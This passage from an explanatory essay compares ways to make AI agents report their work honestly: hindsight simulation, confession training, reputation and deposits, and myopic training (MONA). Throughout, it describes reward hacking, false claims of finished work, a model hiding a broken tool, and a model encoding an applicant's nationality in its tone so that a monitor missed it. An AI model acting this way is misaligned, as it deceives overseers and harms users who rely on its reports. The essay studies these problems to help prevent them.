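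The accounts may have become more accurate without the companies being run any better. Clawbacks may also discourage corrections. Chan and colleagues cite Denis's argument that restatements may fall because managers don't want to trigger a clawback by disclosing an error. In the reporting model, this lowers *h*, the reward for an honest admission.

Developers of AI agents could face the same kind of substitution. If a developer used OverclaimBench's lenient rule to penalise false claims in training, the model might learn to read one line of each file and truthfully report that it had opened them all.

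### Showing the judge an outcome

Developers can delay an AI's reward too, but waiting a month to score each training attempt would be slow. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome instead. They call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS. In their main experiment, it works as follows:

1. A simulated customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see all the product details.
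2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next, including whether the product has the feature.
4. A judge, also a language model, compares two such interactions and chooses the better one, knowing how each turned out.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to act as it did in the preferred interactions.

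In ordinary training on customer feedback, the judge has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the guess depends on what the chatbot said. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K resolution therefore gets a better rating. In RLHS, the world model can simulate the product without seeing the conversation, so a false promise doesn't change whether the simulated television has the feature.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a judge's choices approach the ideal ones as the judge sees further into the future. They assume that the judge discounts later values by a factor γ, as in the earlier formula for returns, and is more likely to prefer whichever interaction has the higher total. If the judge sees *N* steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two interactions is off by at most

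γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest value per step − lowest value per step) / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and values between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 with ten steps of it and 0.38 with thirty. The formula covers only the consequences that come after the judge stops watching, not mistakes in the simulation.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. Both scales run from −1 to 1. The customer's real benefit is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

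| When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a larger model simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the chatbot's own model simulated the outcome | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers were very satisfied when the model was trained on immediate feedback, but most had bought the wrong thing. The last row suggests that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to help. The study with 200 people, which used a newer Llama model, had similar results. In it, 64% of participants regretted their decision when the model was trained on immediate feedback, compared with 23% when it was trained with hindsight. Hindsight training also helped a little on other tasks, raising the average score on a set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50.

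A shop is an easy case because the world model only has to determine whether a product has a listed feature. To judge "ready to ship" in the payments case, the world model would have to simulate a month of payments and refunds, including the ones that produce wrong balances. If it left those out, the simulated month would look successful and the judge would reward the false assurance. If the developer already knew which refunds to simulate, the agent could run them as a test before reporting. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulations.

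### Rewarding the confession apart from the work

A principal can also raise *h*, the reward for admitting that work is unfinished, but the agent may then stop early to collect it. Confession training avoids this problem. After its main answer, the model writes a separate account of any misbehaviour, and the developer rewards this account for honesty alone. A model that did everything properly can earn the same reward by saying so.

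In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried having models confess to misbehavior. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a related method, reports that the OpenAI models seldom misbehaved without revealing it in the confession.

This method needs much less checking. In the earlier training example, the grader had to catch 70% of false claims for honesty to earn as much as lying. Suppose instead that the model has already received its reward for the work. A truthful confession then earns a further reward of 1, and so does a false denial unless the grader catches it. If the grader always recognises a truthful confession, any chance of getting caught makes confessing the better choice. If it wrongly rejects 10% of truthful confessions, it has to catch more than 10% of false denials to keep confessing the better choice.

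This works only if confessing doesn't reduce the model's reward for the original work. If a developer uses the confession to mark down that work, the model again has an incentive to hide the gap. But if the developer leaves the original reward alone, training may still encourage a false report that only the confession corrects, so someone has to read both. A confession also can't reveal errors the model hasn't detected, so it would miss cases where agents stopped because their tests passed and mistakenly concluded that they had finished.

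*Split Personality Training* raises another possible problem with confession training, which changes the same model that does the work and so could in theory make it worse at its job. The paper's alternative puts an honest second personality in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the model does the work, but it also can't make the original report more honest.

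We don't yet know how far honesty in one kind of confession carries over to others. *Split Personality Training* describes an experiment in which models learned to admit simple factual mistakes and then also admitted hidden goals in quite different tests. But GPT-5's training on impossible tasks didn't stop it from hiding a broken tool.

### A name that outlives its staff

A departing reporter has more reason to be honest if the consequences will fall on something they still value. In 1990 the economist David Kreps argued that a firm's name can be such a thing, because an owner who is about to retire can sell the firm, and the price depends on its reputation.

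Suppose a firm would sell for 20 with a clean record and for 10 if a false report is exposed first. If the false report gains the owner 6, the owner does better by being honest when the chance of exposure before the sale is above 60%. If the fault appears only after the sale, the buyer bears the loss, so a cautious buyer might hold back part of the price for a year.

Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation deals with groups whose members outsiders can't easily tell apart. A good reputation benefits every member, and each member's misconduct harms the rest. A newcomer may inherit the group's bad reputation and, expecting distrust however they behave, have less reason to behave well. Instances of one AI model are such a group, except that a good reputation mainly benefits the developer.

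The developer is an obvious party to hold responsible because it decides what training rewards. The company that sells the agent's services could also put down a deposit, which it would lose if a report proved false. In the reporting model, a departing agent gains 3 by lying when the principal checks one report in five. If there is an even chance that somebody later traces the failure to the report, a deposit of 7.5 cancels that gain (0.8 × 0.5 × 7.5 = 3). The deposit gives the seller a reason to prevent false reports, even if the instance doesn't care about losing the money.

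### Can an AI agent have a reputation of its own?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation cannot work for language-model agents themselves. They describe reputation as a loop in which others observe what someone does and attach a rating to that person's name, the rating affects who will hire them, and the prospect of losing work makes them behave better.

For the loop to work, they say, the rated party must keep the same identity, behave consistently and deal with others repeatedly. Both sides must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe it. Losing a good name must hurt, getting a new one must be expensive, and others must learn from seeing someone punished. Hu and colleagues find four features of AI agents that undermine these conditions:

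| Feature | Effect on reputation |
|---|---|
| An operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory | Old ratings describe a different system under the same name |
| Behaviour changes with the role a prompt assigns | Good conduct in one setting may not predict conduct in another |
| The model's weights don't change during use, and its memory is removable | Punishment may teach the agent nothing lasting |
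| Copying and replacing agents costs almost nothing | An operator can discard a damaged name and start again |

An agent could also complete thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours to earn a high rating, then cheat on a valuable one. This is the opportunist's strategy in Sobel's theory of credibility, carried out much faster.

An agent's reputation can be useful even if the agent doesn't care about it, just as a car's repair record helps people choose which make to buy. Suppose a developer keeps one version of a model unchanged, and an outside auditor checks 200 of its reports and finds 30 false. A buyer can then expect roughly 15% of similar reports to be false, give or take five percentage points. If that rate is too high, buyers can go elsewhere, which gives the developer a reason to retrain the model.

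Hu and colleagues answer a similar point about corporations, which have reputations but no bodies or feelings. They say corporate reputation works because shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses. But an AI developer has all of these people too, so this answer partly supports the reply.

Some cases are less straightforward. Companies update models without telling users, and a model may behave well while an auditor is watching and differently afterwards. When one agent delegates to another, the person nominally in charge may take the blame for something they barely understood or controlled. Some agents may have no identifiable owner.

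One of their proposals is to tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change in the model, instructions, tools or memory resets its reputation. They acknowledge that this has a "granularity problem". If every change counts, an agent that keeps notes becomes a new agent after each job and never builds a record. But if small changes are exempt, an operator may make one that matters without resetting the agent's reputation.

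The reply seems strong enough for a payments company that buys reviews from a known supplier, because the company can ask which version did the work and hold the supplier to its contract. The argument against reputation is more convincing for anonymous agents in an open market. For such agents, Hu and colleagues prefer continuous monitoring with automatic restrictions, which means raising *q* in the reporting model.

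### The danger of rewarding late outcomes

The main objection to the remedies that reward an agent for what happens later is that they may teach an AI model to plan further ahead and to interfere with how people later judge its work. Suppose a developer rewards the payments agent for a low number of customer complaints in the month after release. The agent could earn this by reviewing the code properly, or by making the complaint form so awkward that customers give up. An instance can set up this kind of tampering before it ends, even though it can't act afterwards.

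Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this multi-step reward hacking, which means getting an undeserved reward through a plan that requires at least two steps. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), aims to prevent it by training the agent to optimize only for short-term reward, while the judge considers the long-term consequences of its actions.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA ignores later rewards and counts only the reward for the action itself:

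reward = immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like but must make that estimate without seeing the action's results.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then code. The overseer gives a reward of 1 for thorough tests and 0.9 for weak ones. The code then earns an average of 0.5 with thorough tests and 1 with weak ones. Ordinary training favours weak tests because their total reward is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for thorough tests. MONA favours thorough tests because it adjusts the test-writing using only the reward for the tests, which is 1 for thorough tests and 0.9 for weak ones.

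Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, the agent's objective gives it no incentive to control anything that happens after the current step. But training a model on a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee that the model will be short-sighted.

The MONA test-writing experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. With ordinary training, the model's code scored well on the simple tests it wrote for itself but badly on hidden tests. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but better on the hidden ones. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve.

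In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues made nationality predict the right decision every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

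The hidden messages returned when the overseer based approval on whether the loan decision was right. In this version, a frozen copy of the model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the model learned to pass the nationality to the copy. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a warning about methods like RLHS, because a judge who sees only that a plan worked may reward it without understanding how it worked.

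The shopping experiments don't settle this dispute, because the chatbot had no way to tamper with the products. RLHS addresses false statements that please the judge immediately, whereas MONA addresses early actions that set up a later reward.

### What short-sighted training gives up

MONA can't stop an agent from misleading its overseer in a single step. Writing "I have read all 221 modules" takes one step, and if the overseer believes it, the agent gets the reward at once. Farquhar and colleagues say the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. Comparing reports with the log is therefore just as important with MONA as without it.

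MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have taught the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for systems whose plans people may be unable to judge safely, but they don't recommend MONA for today's models. They advise developers to improve their monitoring for reward hacking first.

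Choosing the size of a step is another compromise. If one step covers the whole payments review, the agent can skip files, weaken the tests and write a false report within it, and MONA offers no protection. If each command is a separate step, the overseer has to judge the value of opening a single file. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

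A developer could still learn from late outcomes without using them to reward the agent. When someone discovers the wrong balances, the developer could find out why the overseer approved the review and tell future overseers to check which files the agent opened. But if overseers learned to approve whatever had preceded good results, agents could again earn approval for tricks that nobody understood.
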